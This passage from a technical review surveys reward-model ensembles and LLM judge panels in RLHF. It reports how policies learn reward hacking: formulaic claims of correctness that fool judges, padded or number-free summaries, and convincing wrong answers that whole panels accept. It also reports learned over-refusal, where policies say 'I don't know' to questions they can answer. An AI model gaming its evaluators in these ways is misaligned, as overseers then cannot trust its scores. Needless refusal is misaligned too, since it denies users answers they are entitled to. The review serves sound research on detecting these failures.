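- Reddit summaries also copied more. The longest passage shared with the original post doubled in length, although labellers had favoured copying only slightly.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter.
- These news summaries also left out numbers.

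The researchers plotted these changes only for separately pretrained ensembles that used the mean score and for policies trained against each member alone, so the plots don't directly test a pessimistic rule. Such a rule might have helped with the lists, because only three of the five single-member policies reached the 50% level. On news summaries, all five single-member policies wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. When every member rewards a change, the minimum score rises. The mean minus the standard deviation also rises, unless the members' scores spread apart quickly.

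The missing numbers are a different problem from the lists. A summary that states fewer specific facts is less likely to contradict its source, so the reward models may have correctly scored it as more consistent. The objective did not include informativeness, and no estimate of uncertainty would reveal this omission, because every reward model could predict consistency perfectly and still reward an uninformative summary.

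### Why unfamiliar responses may cause little disagreement

Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data. For a reward model, the cases near the boundary are pairs of responses that are hard to rank, where small differences between the members can change which response wins. Reinforcement learning moves the policy beyond these cases to responses unlike the training data, where the members may all extrapolate the same trend and therefore agree.

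Suppose labellers compared summaries of 20 to 40 words and tended to prefer the longer one. Five reward models trained on these comparisons learn to add 0.090, 0.095, 0.100, 0.105 and 0.110 points for each extra word. They add an average of 1.0 point to a summary 10 words longer than usual, with a standard deviation of 0.07. They add an average of 10 points to a summary 100 words longer than usual, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

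If extra length stops helping after the first 10 words, the average score for the very long summary is 9 points too high. Subtracting one standard deviation removes 0.7 points of that error, and a policy trained on the penalized score would still write very long summaries. Disagreement grows with distance in this example, but the shared error is almost 13 times as large.

A KL penalty would still heavily penalize such long summaries if the starting policy almost never writes them. This helps explain why Coste and colleagues needed a small KL penalty alongside their ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues also regard KL penalties and better reward models as complementary. They recommend studying uncertainty estimates that explicitly represent distance from the labelled responses, and warn that dropout could fail in the same way as an ensemble.

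### Panels of judges from different developers

Language models can also act as judges without training on comparisons. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade-school mathematics by asking a judge "Is the answer correct?" They gave the judge the problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the judge would reply "Yes", and the training objective had no KL term.

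Training the model on its own judgments of its solutions at first worked about as well as checking answers against a key, and accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%. When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, and they repeated the final answer or contained the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

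Rentschler and Roberts then tried a panel of four judges: the model in training and frozen versions of Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral NeMo, each from a different developer. The reward was the average of their four log-probabilities. This reward rose more smoothly than the reward from one judge, but accuracy eventually collapsed in the same way. The policy had learned patterns of reasoning that most judges scored highly even when the solution was wrong.

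This panel had no penalty for disagreement, so it did not fully test pessimism, although averaging logarithms is somewhat cautious. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average probability is 0.68, the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of 0.29, and the minimum is 0.01. One of the four judges was also the policy itself, so the panel was less independent than its size suggests.

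Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested a panel that accepts an answer only if every judge does, which is worst-case optimization applied to yes-or-no verdicts. Zhou first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to prefer answers that it had itself accepted as correct. The model answered mathematics problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Its acceptance rate for its own answers rose from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%.

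A panel of this Qwen model, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 then judged the same policy's answers. In the run with the most conservative results, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 44% before training to 55% afterwards. Over three runs, the average after training was 65%. The panel also became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the most conservative run, the gap between its acceptance rates for the two fell from 31 percentage points to 9.

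In that run, Llama alone accepted 57% of the wrong answers after training, and requiring Qwen and Gemma to agree lowered that rate by less than 2 percentage points. The policy had trained only against Qwen's verdicts, but judges from other developers also accepted its more convincing mistakes. Zhou also trained policies directly against the unanimous verdict. This did not solve the problem, and it shifted the verdicts of a judge outside the panel even more.

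The experiment exaggerates the usual gap between acceptance and accuracy. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, which the answer format kept near 80%. When a similar policy wrote out its reasoning and was right 84% of the time before training, the gap was about 9 percentage points. But the unanimous rule's 55% failure rate doesn't depend on how common wrong answers are, because it is calculated only over wrong answers.

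Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that a panel's scores cannot reveal an error that all its members share without an outside signal or extra assumption. The measures that worked in these two studies added information. Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the correct answer for 10% of the training problems, which kept accuracy stable during extended training. Showing it for 1% worked almost as well.

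Zhou obtained new information from the judge itself by making it commit to its own answer before using the candidate answer. A judge told only to recompute the answer accepted 72% of wrong answers. Requiring it to commit first reduced this to 1.2%, even though it could still see the candidate answer. This method works only if the judge can solve the problem. If the judge solves it independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its own error rate, about 7% on these problems, is an upper limit on false acceptances.

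### What a policy learns from a jury's mistakes

In the hacks described so far, responses scored too high. A judge can also reject correct answers, and a policy trained on its verdicts may then stop giving them. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this in 814 training runs with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as policies. The policies answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". An accepted answer received a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. A KL penalty discouraged the policy from drifting away from the original model.

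The judges were five language models of 8 to 13 billion parameters, each from a different developer. Each gave the probability that an answer was correct, without seeing the correct answer. At the usual threshold of 0.5 they accepted too many wrong answers, and policies trained on their verdicts rarely abstained. Yue and Vance therefore raised the thresholds until each judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. Three of the judges needed thresholds between 0.97 and 0.998, so they had rated most of the answers they rejected as probably correct.

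This strictness resembles pessimism, since an answer earns nothing unless the judge is almost certain of it. It also unexpectedly led Llama to stop answering some questions it could answer correctly. The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, but one judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training against that judge, Llama said "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 other former capitals it had previously got right. It still answered almost every question about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had said it didn't know.

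To check that these few verdicts were responsible, they replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts copied from another judge and changed only the 12 answers about former capitals. The table shows how many of the former capitals outside the training data each policy then refused, as an average of two runs:

| Rejected answers out of 12 | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
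| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The effect also appeared with less strict verdicts. When the verdicts came from a list that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused 5% of the former capitals if all 12 training answers were accepted and 90% if all 12 were rejected.

Yue and Vance then formed a jury from all five judges. It accepted an answer if at least three of them did, with thresholds set so that the jury also accepted 35% of answers. Overall, the jury distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than its members did, but it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 former capitals, depending on the policy. In four training runs per policy, Qwen came to refuse 85% of the former capitals it had known, and Llama 95%. With single judges, the rates had been 53% to 82% for Qwen and 89% to 98% for Llama.

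Part of this loss comes from strictness alone. When the researchers used the answer key but rejected correct answers at random until the policies abstained as often as those trained with single judges, Qwen refused 19% of questions about former capitals and Llama refused 50%. The rest comes from the judges' shared tendency to reject correct answers to this kind of question. When one judge rejected a correct answer in the same dataset, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

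A majority vote is the median of the verdicts, so the jury did not penalize disagreement. A unanimous rule with the same thresholds would have made this error worse, because it rejects every answer a majority rejects, plus others. A less strict jury looked more promising. Single judges with a 50% acceptance rate rejected four to eight of the 12 capitals, while the less strict jury rejected only two to four when it accepted as many wrong answers as they did. The researchers did not train a policy with this jury.

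Mistakes that only one judge makes mattered much less on new questions. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy often memorized it for that question. A judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than the other judges did on the training questions, but only 3 points more often on new questions, so about 9% of the effect carried over. In a comparison that also counted errors common to all the judges, about 26% carried over. When a grader rewarded long answers regardless of whether they were right, 67% carried over.

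An ensemble is good at removing the errors of individual members, but in this experiment those errors rarely affected new questions. The errors that did carry over depended on visible features of the question or answer, such as topic or length, and several judges can easily share such preferences. The lists and long summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues found fit this pattern. However, the figures come from short factual questions. In a preliminary check on open-ended requests, the judges' rejections weren't concentrated in particular categories, so Yue and Vance could not test the effect there.

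The problem did not occur with better judges. When the judge was Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, the trained policies never refused questions about former capitals they had known. Neither did policies trained with the Qwen judge at its usual threshold when that judge was given the correct answer.

A signal from the policy itself also worked fairly well. Yue and Vance drew 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, they rewarded that answer, and otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". This method needed no judge or labels, and the resulting policies scored on average within 0.2 points out of 100 of those trained with the answer key. The policies trained without the key refused about 10% of the questions about former capitals.

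This method measures the policy's uncertainty about its answer instead of a judge's uncertainty about the reward, and it fails when the policy is consistently wrong. On one set of trivia questions, Qwen's answers just above the 20-vote threshold were right only 47% of the time, and the policy trained on them scored 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. A threshold of 27 votes corrected this, but finding a suitable threshold requires some labelled questions.

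## How strongly the errors of different models are correlated

An ensemble whose members reject the same correct answers is little better than a single model. The correlation between members' errors determines how much averaging reduces the ensemble's error and how much of the remaining error shows up as disagreement between members.

### Shared and private errors

Suppose each of K reward models scores a response with an error that averages zero and has variance s². We can split member i's error into a shared part c, which is the same for every member, and a private part uᵢ, which is independent of everything else:

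eᵢ = c + uᵢ, where c has variance ρs² and uᵢ has variance (1 − ρ)s².

The correlation between any two members' errors is then ρ. Averaging the scores leaves c as it was and divides the variance of the private part by K, so the error of the mean has variance

s² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

Disagreement is the variance of the ensemble members' scores for one response. The true reward and the shared error are the same for all members, so neither affects it. On average, disagreement equals (1 − ρ)s², the variance of each member's private error, where s² is the variance of a member's total error and ρ is the correlation between two members' errors.

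With five members, ρ = 0.8 and s = 1, the disagreement is 0.2. (UWO's formula divides by K instead of K − 1 and would give 0.16.) A developer who believed the members were independent would divide 0.2 by five and estimate the error variance of the mean as 0.04. The true variance is 0.84, which is 21 times as much.

The effective number of votes is the number of independent members whose average would be equally accurate:

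K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

| Members | Error variance, ρ = 0.8 | Effective votes, ρ = 0.8 | Error variance, ρ = 0.2 | Effective votes, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.21 | 4.8 |

However many members join, the error variance stays above ρs² and the effective votes stay below 1/ρ.

A larger penalty coefficient doesn't solve this. In the example with ρ = 0.8, a penalty of two standard deviations of the members' scores is 0.89, about one standard deviation of the mean's true error. Doubling the coefficient would make the penalty large enough on average, but the penalty would fall mostly on responses with large private errors, because disagreement between members doesn't measure the shared error c. A larger coefficient could still help if shared and private errors both tend to grow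 as responses move away from the labelled data.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used published answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% if models chose at random among the wrong options. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, it was 60%, compared with 33% at random. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong option, but the members of an ensemble would still make the same errors on those questions.

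On the Hugging Face data, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for two with the same architecture. Accuracy had a separate effect, with agreement 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 13.5 points higher on HELM when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HELM, having the same developer added only 2.2 points.

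In a third dataset, which is closer to reward modelling, twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. Kim and colleagues rated some of the pairs themselves and measured how far each model's ratings differed from theirs. For two models of average accuracy from different developers, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65, which would limit an ensemble of any size to about 1.5 effective votes.

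Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure that accurate models would not score highly on just for being right. Their measure, CAPA, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time on ten-option questions would agree on about 81% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.47. The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

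Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and the trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. The similarity measure, CAPA, also counts matching correct answers, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out, so it does not measure only shared errors.

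They also found that judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. After adjusting for the accuracy of the model being judged, the correlation between similarity and marks was between 0.35 and 0.65 for all nine judges. This is a concern for RLHF because the policy and its reward model often come from the same family.

### How many votes a panel is worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula for effective votes to nine judges from seven model families. The judges classified whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority of 100 human annotators defined the right answer. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. A panel of independent judges with the same error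 rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of these unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their errors were independent.

Choosing judges from different families hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes. More complex voting rules closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with weights set using the correct answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Human annotators were more independent. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

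Other panels give similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges, made by giving each of five small open models two prompts. It also tested three newer models from different developers: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured 21 judge configurations that checked product labels for online shops.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Limit for any number of judges |
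|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Kohli, preference pairs | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues, newer models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

The number of independent votes a panel is worth depends on how they are counted. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), a panel of 32 judges was worth about two votes by this kind of measure, but between 4.2 and 6.5 by a measure of how varied its error patterns were. A panel with a low count can still be useful, since the *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its members.

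Models whose errors are highly correlated can still have a small shared error if each model is rarely wrong. On the same preference pairs, the three newer models were right 92% of the time and had an error correlation of 0.56, while five of the open judges were right 66% of the time and had an error correlation of 0.20. A judge that is wrong with probability p has an error variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.07 for the newer models and 0.22 for the open ones. Multiplying by the correlation gives a shared variance of about 0.04 for both groups. Two of the newer models would both be wrong on about 5% of pairs, and two of the open ones on about 16%.

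The newer models' errors are more correlated mainly because so few of those errors are unique to one model. Better reward models would thus have less total error, but disagreement between them would reveal a smaller share of it. This fits the results of Coste and colleagues and of Eisenstein and colleagues, in which penalizing disagreement helped most when the reward models were small.

Average correlation can also make worst-case optimization look safer than it is. This method overrates a response only if every model in the ensemble does. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 15 frontier models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.46. A standard statistical model with that correlation predicts that all 15 would be wrong on 0.11% of questions, but they were all wrong on 3.3%. That is only 16 questions, but even the low end of the confidence interval, 1.9%, is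 far above the prediction.

The average correlation between judges can also mislead when errors are confined to part of a panel. Hossain and colleagues simulated failures in which judges favour an answer because of its position. As these failures became more common, the average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel seemed more independent even though its majority verdicts became less reliable.

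### Why disagreement can't detect a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Their proof adds any amount h to the true reward and subtracts h from every member's error, which leaves every score, and anything computed from the scores, unchanged.

They then work out how much damage a search can do. Suppose best-of-n sampling returns the response with the highest mean score, and the error of the mean is normally distributed with variance v. Apart from a constant for each prompt, the winner's score exceeds its true reward by at most

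√(2v ln n)

on average, and its true reward falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice that amount. With v = 0.84, the first bound is 2.8 points for 100 candidates and 3.9 for 10,000. A developer who assumed independence would use v = 0.04 and calculate 0.6 points for 100 candidates.

The guarantee also covers other error distributions, provided their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Each new candidate can depend on earlier scores, but only if the errors stay within the same limits after every step. Reinforcement learning can easily break that condition by moving the policy to responses with larger errors, and Afrin and Shihab say their result does not cover this case.

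Another experiment used five real reward models to score 32 candidate solutions per grade-school math problem. Compared with using a single model, averaging all five scores reduced the overstatement of the winning solution's score and picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often. Neither taking the minimum score nor penalizing uncertainty clearly beat averaging. However, the model that wrote the solutions was right only 3% of the time, which left little room for any rule to do better.

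### Measuring the shared part from outside

Afrin and Shihab use the term "anchor" for an outside measure of quality, such as an answer key or a separate judge. Subtracting the anchor from each member's score estimates that member's error. But any noise in the anchor affects all these estimates equally, so it looks like a shared error. If the true variance of the error in the members' mean score is 0.84 and the anchor's noise has a variance of 0.5, the estimated variance will be 1.34. The correlation of 0.65 that Kim and colleagues found for résumés may be too high for this reason, since they treated one set of human ratings as the truth.

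Using two anchors with independent errors solves the problem. Each anchor gives an estimate of the ensemble's error on each response. The anchors' separate noise averages out in the covariance between the two estimates, which leaves the variance of the ensemble's error. In simulations, this method came within 0.002 of the true variance of 0.625 at every noise level tested.

Suitable anchors are hard to find for open-ended prompts, where RLHF needs them most. When Afrin and Shihab compared two learned judges from different families, the judges' rank correlation was 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one was a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts. Afrin and Shihab also calculate that the method would need roughly 100,000 pairs of solutions to give a useful guarantee. With 80 pairs, the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, while the estimated variance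 was typically 0.017.

### From fixed questions to trained policies

Nearly all these correlations were measured on fixed questions, and optimization changes which errors matter. If an ensemble has five members and ρ = 0.2, the members share 20% of their error variance. Averaging their scores reduces the unshared part from 0.80 to 0.16, so the shared part is 0.20 of a total variance of 0.36. If the errors are normally distributed, about 56% of the overestimate in a response chosen for its high mean score is shared. With 50 members, it would be 93%. A policy can therefore end up exploiting mostly shared errors even when the correlation on a benchmark is modest.

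This calculation assumes that ρ stays the same during training, which no one has established. The growing divergence that Eisenstein and colleagues saw during reinforcement learning suggests that private errors grew, yet their policies still found shared hacks.

Training can also amplify a shared tendency. In Yue and Vance's experiments, one judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about the capitals of former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy trained on its verdicts refused to answer 89% of the questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. Llama policies also refused most of the questions about former states for which their own judges would have accepted the correct answer. The judges' error rates on fixed answers would not have predicted either result.

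The members of a reward ensemble usually share a pretrained model and training labels, so their errors are probably more correlated than those of the models in the surveys, which are mostly general-purpose language models from several developers. Hossain and colleagues found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. In an earlier test by Afrin and Shihab, four reward models from three families provided about as much information as 1.5 independent votes, though the only reference was another learned judge, whose noise may have lowered that number.

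### Reducing or finding shared errors

Eisenstein and colleagues got better ensembles by pretraining the models separately, and pretraining them on different data should help more. The surveys provide only indirect evidence for this, because none of them changed the data while keeping everything else fixed. Using judges from different companies is not a good substitute for using different pretraining data. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would make nine judges equivalent to 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2.

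Mixing strong and weak models lowers the correlation. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of a frontier judge and an open one. Adding five open judges to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the main benchmark, this mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three newer models alone. The weaker judges made many more errors, though their errors were more independent.

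Giving judges different evidence is more promising, because it can reduce both the correlation and the size of the errors. A judge that runs code or reads a source can catch a mistake that looks convincing to every judge without that evidence. *JuryProbe* (2026) does this selectively, checking factual claims against evidence when a panel's decision to accept them is riskier. In Yue and Vance's experiments, policies trained by a judge that could see the reference answer scored 3.1 points higher (out of 100) on new questions than policies trained on their own majority answers. However, many qualities that reward models score, such as tact or clarity, have no reference answer.

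For these qualities, people have to check some of the responses. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to choose a voting rule for each dataset, but the gain was only 0.12 percentage points and could have been due to chance. Labels are more useful for finding shared errors directly, especially if they cover what the policy currently writes. If a flaw appears in 1% of responses, 100 random checks have a 37% chance of missing it. Once training has spread the flaw to half the responses, ten checks have about a 0.1% chance of missing it.

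Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when an automated judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, statistically correcting its verdicts can at most halve the number of trusted labels required. People who share the original labellers' biases will approve the same mistakes.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for errors before a policy finds them. Their method, REFORM, generates two kinds of response:

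- To find good responses that score too low, it starts with a language model that follows the human preferences. At each step it takes the most likely next tokens and chooses the one that gives the lowest reward, with an extra term to keep the text fluent.
- To find bad responses that score too high, it starts with a model trained on reversed preferences and chooses tokens that give a high reward.

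REFORM keeps the responses that the reward model ranks wrongly against the original pair, adds them to the data with the correct ranking and retrains the reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang did this for the 5% of comparisons that the reward model already fitted best, which they expected to influence it most. This increased the size of the dataset by about 10%.

On two datasets about helpful and harmless behaviour, the retrained reward models were more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspelled words, but slightly less robust to changes in capitalization. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so both changes could be noise. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that the method finds every failure, and it doesn't identify the causes of the failures it finds.

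REFORM could find errors that a whole ensemble shares, unlike Bukharin and colleagues' search for disagreement. A developer could use it to search for bad responses that get a high score even from the ensemble's lowest-scoring model. Pathmanathan and Huang tested it only on single reward models.

REFORM's weak point is the source of its corrected labels. It assumes that a response is good or bad according to which of two language models wrote it, and both were trained on the same comparisons as the reward model. If labellers favoured confident answers, the "good" model would write such answers and the reward model would score them highly, so the search would find no conflict. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest collecting new human preferences on the responses the search finds, but detecting a bias like this would also require people to check responses where the reward model's score matches the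 assumed label.

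## What caution costs, and what happens when training continues

Suppose a developer knows that a familiar response has a reward of 1.0. An unfamiliar response has an estimated reward of 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1. If the error is normally distributed and averages zero, the unfamiliar response is better 69% of the time, and choosing it gains 0.5 points on average. A penalty of one standard deviation lowers the unfamiliar response's score to 0.5, so a pessimistic policy picks the familiar response and misses that gain.

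The policy then rarely produces the unfamiliar response, so labellers don't see it and the penalty never shrinks. If the developer could learn the response's true reward and then choose the better of the two responses, the average reward would be 1.70, which is more than either choice yields without that information.

The case for the penalty is still that optimization favours overrated responses, so reward errors no longer average zero among the responses it selects. The penalty guards against these errors without removing them, which labelling the responses can do.

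### Staying close to the reference policy before online training

Caution in one stage of training may also fail to prevent reward hacking in the next. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that more conservative offline training, which keeps the policy closer to the reference, led to more reward hacking when training continued online. They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B with DPO, using β values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379, where a higher β is more conservative. They did not subtract reward uncertainty at any stage.

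The researchers then trained each copy online on grade-school mathematics problems. The proxy reward was the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, which had been trained on bootstrap samples of a general set of comparisons. The true reward was accuracy. The researchers expressed both as multiples of their starting values and defined damage as the sum of the amounts by which the proxy's multiple exceeded the accuracy's. The damage was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest.

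This is weak evidence even about closeness to the reference policy. Sahoo and colleagues report no repeated runs, and three results would fall in rising order by chance one time in six. They also used a stronger online KL penalty for copies with a higher β, so the copies differed in both stages. The damage measure is unstable. For most of the training the gap was negative, which counts as no damage, and with the lowest β it swung as far as −3 million. The measure divides by the starting value, so a starting value near zero would explain such a swing.

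Their explanation is that a high β makes the policy's responses less varied, which leaves it fewer ways to improve without exploiting the reward models. But the three policies had almost the same entropy, a measure of variety, before online training (0.81 to 0.82), and the most conservative one gained a little afterwards. In the proof for this step, they derive that entropy rises with β, which is the opposite of the proposition it should support.

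With a higher β, the policy's responses were closer to the reward models' training data, but the reward models' scores for them varied more. The average standard deviation rose with β, from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09. If repeated runs confirmed this, a penalty on distance from the data and an uncertainty penalty based on the spread of scores would rank the three policies in opposite orders. The experiment doesn't show whether subtracting the uncertainty penalty from the reward would have reduced the hacking.

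### Spreading the policy over several plausible rewards

A policy can also respond to uncertainty about the reward by giving varied responses. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a set of plausible reward functions, each with a probability. Ordinary training maximizes the average of these functions. The paper's objective, ROSA, samples several responses to a prompt and counts only the highest reward among them under each reward function. For each function, the best response gets credit equal to the difference between its reward and the second-highest, so a response that is best under just one plausible reward function can still become more likely.

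Suppose answer A has a 75% chance of being right and answer B has a 25% chance. Ordinary training ends with a policy that always gives A. With two responses per prompt, the best policy under ROSA gives A 75% of the time and B 25%. With eight responses per prompt, the split is 54% to 46%.

This variety helps if someone can check several responses and keep the best. Two draws from the 75–25 policy include the right answer 81% of the time, compared with 75% for always giving A. For a user who sees only one response, the chance of a right answer falls from 75% to 62.5%. ROSA doesn't lower expected reward when the plausible answers are equally likely to be right, but it does in other cases.

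GX-Chen and colleagues compared ROSA with two pessimistic rules, the ensemble minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on competition mathematics with eight simulated judges. Each judge gave a reward of 1 to responses that matched its target answer. Depending on the experiment, six, three or one of the eight targets were correct, and the policy had no information about which ones. ROSA was more robust than ordinary training and both pessimistic rules. It also did better on unseen problems from a 2025 competition, where a problem counted as solved if any of several samples was right.

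The arithmetic of the rewards explains much of the pessimistic rules' trouble. A correct answer would receive the following rewards, while an answer that no judge accepts would receive 0 under every rule:

| Correct judges out of 8 | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0 | −0.21 |

The minimum score across the judges is 0 for every possible answer, because at least one judge always rejects it, so the policy has nothing to learn from. Subtracting the standard deviation gives a correct answer a lower score than an answer every judge rejects, unless more than half the judges are right. Pessimism assumes that the reward models roughly agree on some safe response. This test had no such response, but in RLHF the reference policy usually produces many.

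ROSA doesn't protect against shared errors either. If every plausible reward function overrates the same response, that response scores highest under all of them and the policy converges on it.

### Choosing which responses to label

Uncertainty can also direct the labelling budget. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, trained an ensemble of ten small reward heads on the internal representations of Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. For each prompt, the language model wrote 100 responses, and the system chose two for a simulated judge to compare. The judge was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro. The researchers tried four ways of choosing the pair:

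- Passive sampling takes two responses at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with high predicted rewards and uses no uncertainty estimate.
- Infomax takes the pair for which the heads' predictions of the judge's choice vary most.
- Double Thompson sampling picks a head at random and takes its favourite response, then keeps drawing heads until one has a different favourite. After 30 failed tries, it takes a random response as the other half of the pair.

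They then used each reward model to pick the best of 100 responses and measured how often the judge preferred it to an ordinary response. Double Thompson sampling did best. With about 3,000 labels, it matched what passive sampling achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well at the start but later fell far behind. The researchers suggest that it kept gathering information about responses whether or not that information helped to identify the best one. For example, labeling a pair of poor responses can resolve a lot of uncertainty without helping to find the best response.

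The rules also handle shared errors differently. If all ten heads overrate the same response, they agree about it, so infomax will tend to choose other pairs. Double Thompson sampling will select that response as every head's favourite and, after 30 tries, have the judge compare it with a random one. The judge's label can then expose the error, provided the judge doesn't share it.

Gleave and Irving found no such benefit from choosing comparisons by disagreement. But they used human labels and chose from only 16 existing comparisons at a time, while 100 new responses can form 4,950 pairs. Either difference could matter, and only an experiment with human labels could show how much of the gain remains outside simulation.

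*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, also trained the policy. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the judge was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, and the system sent the judge the pair on which 100 reward heads disagreed most. After every 64 choices by the judge, the system updated both the reward model and the policy. Fewer than 20,000 choices gave the same win rate as 200,000 choices in offline RLHF, which collects all its labels, on responses from the starting policy, before training.

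The tenfold gain comes from combining continual updating with uncertainty-guided labelling. The researchers also project a 1,000-fold gain at a million labels. That projection extends the offline curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as they tested, and assumes that both methods' win rates eventually approach 100%.

Their rule for choosing pairs is essentially infomax, which had performed worse than double Thompson sampling two years earlier. It probably works here partly because the candidates come from a policy that keeps improving, so fewer labels go to poor responses. However, the same judge supplied the labels and measured the win rates, so the experiment can't detect the judge's biases.

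### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

A stronger model can replace the labeller during training. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 6,800 human comparisons to predict which of two responses is better. Predicting the difference in reward directly avoids the arbitrary constant that can distort disagreement between ordinary reward models. The model's uncertainty estimate grows as a pair's features move away from those of the labelled pairs, much like the margin in AdvPO. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, judges the pair instead.

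The table compares accuracy on two benchmarks when pairs were chosen for the judge by uncertainty and when the same number were chosen at random. On RewardBench, the reward model alone was right 87.3% of the time and the judge alone 92.3%. On the harder RM-Bench, the figures were 68.0% and 88.1%.

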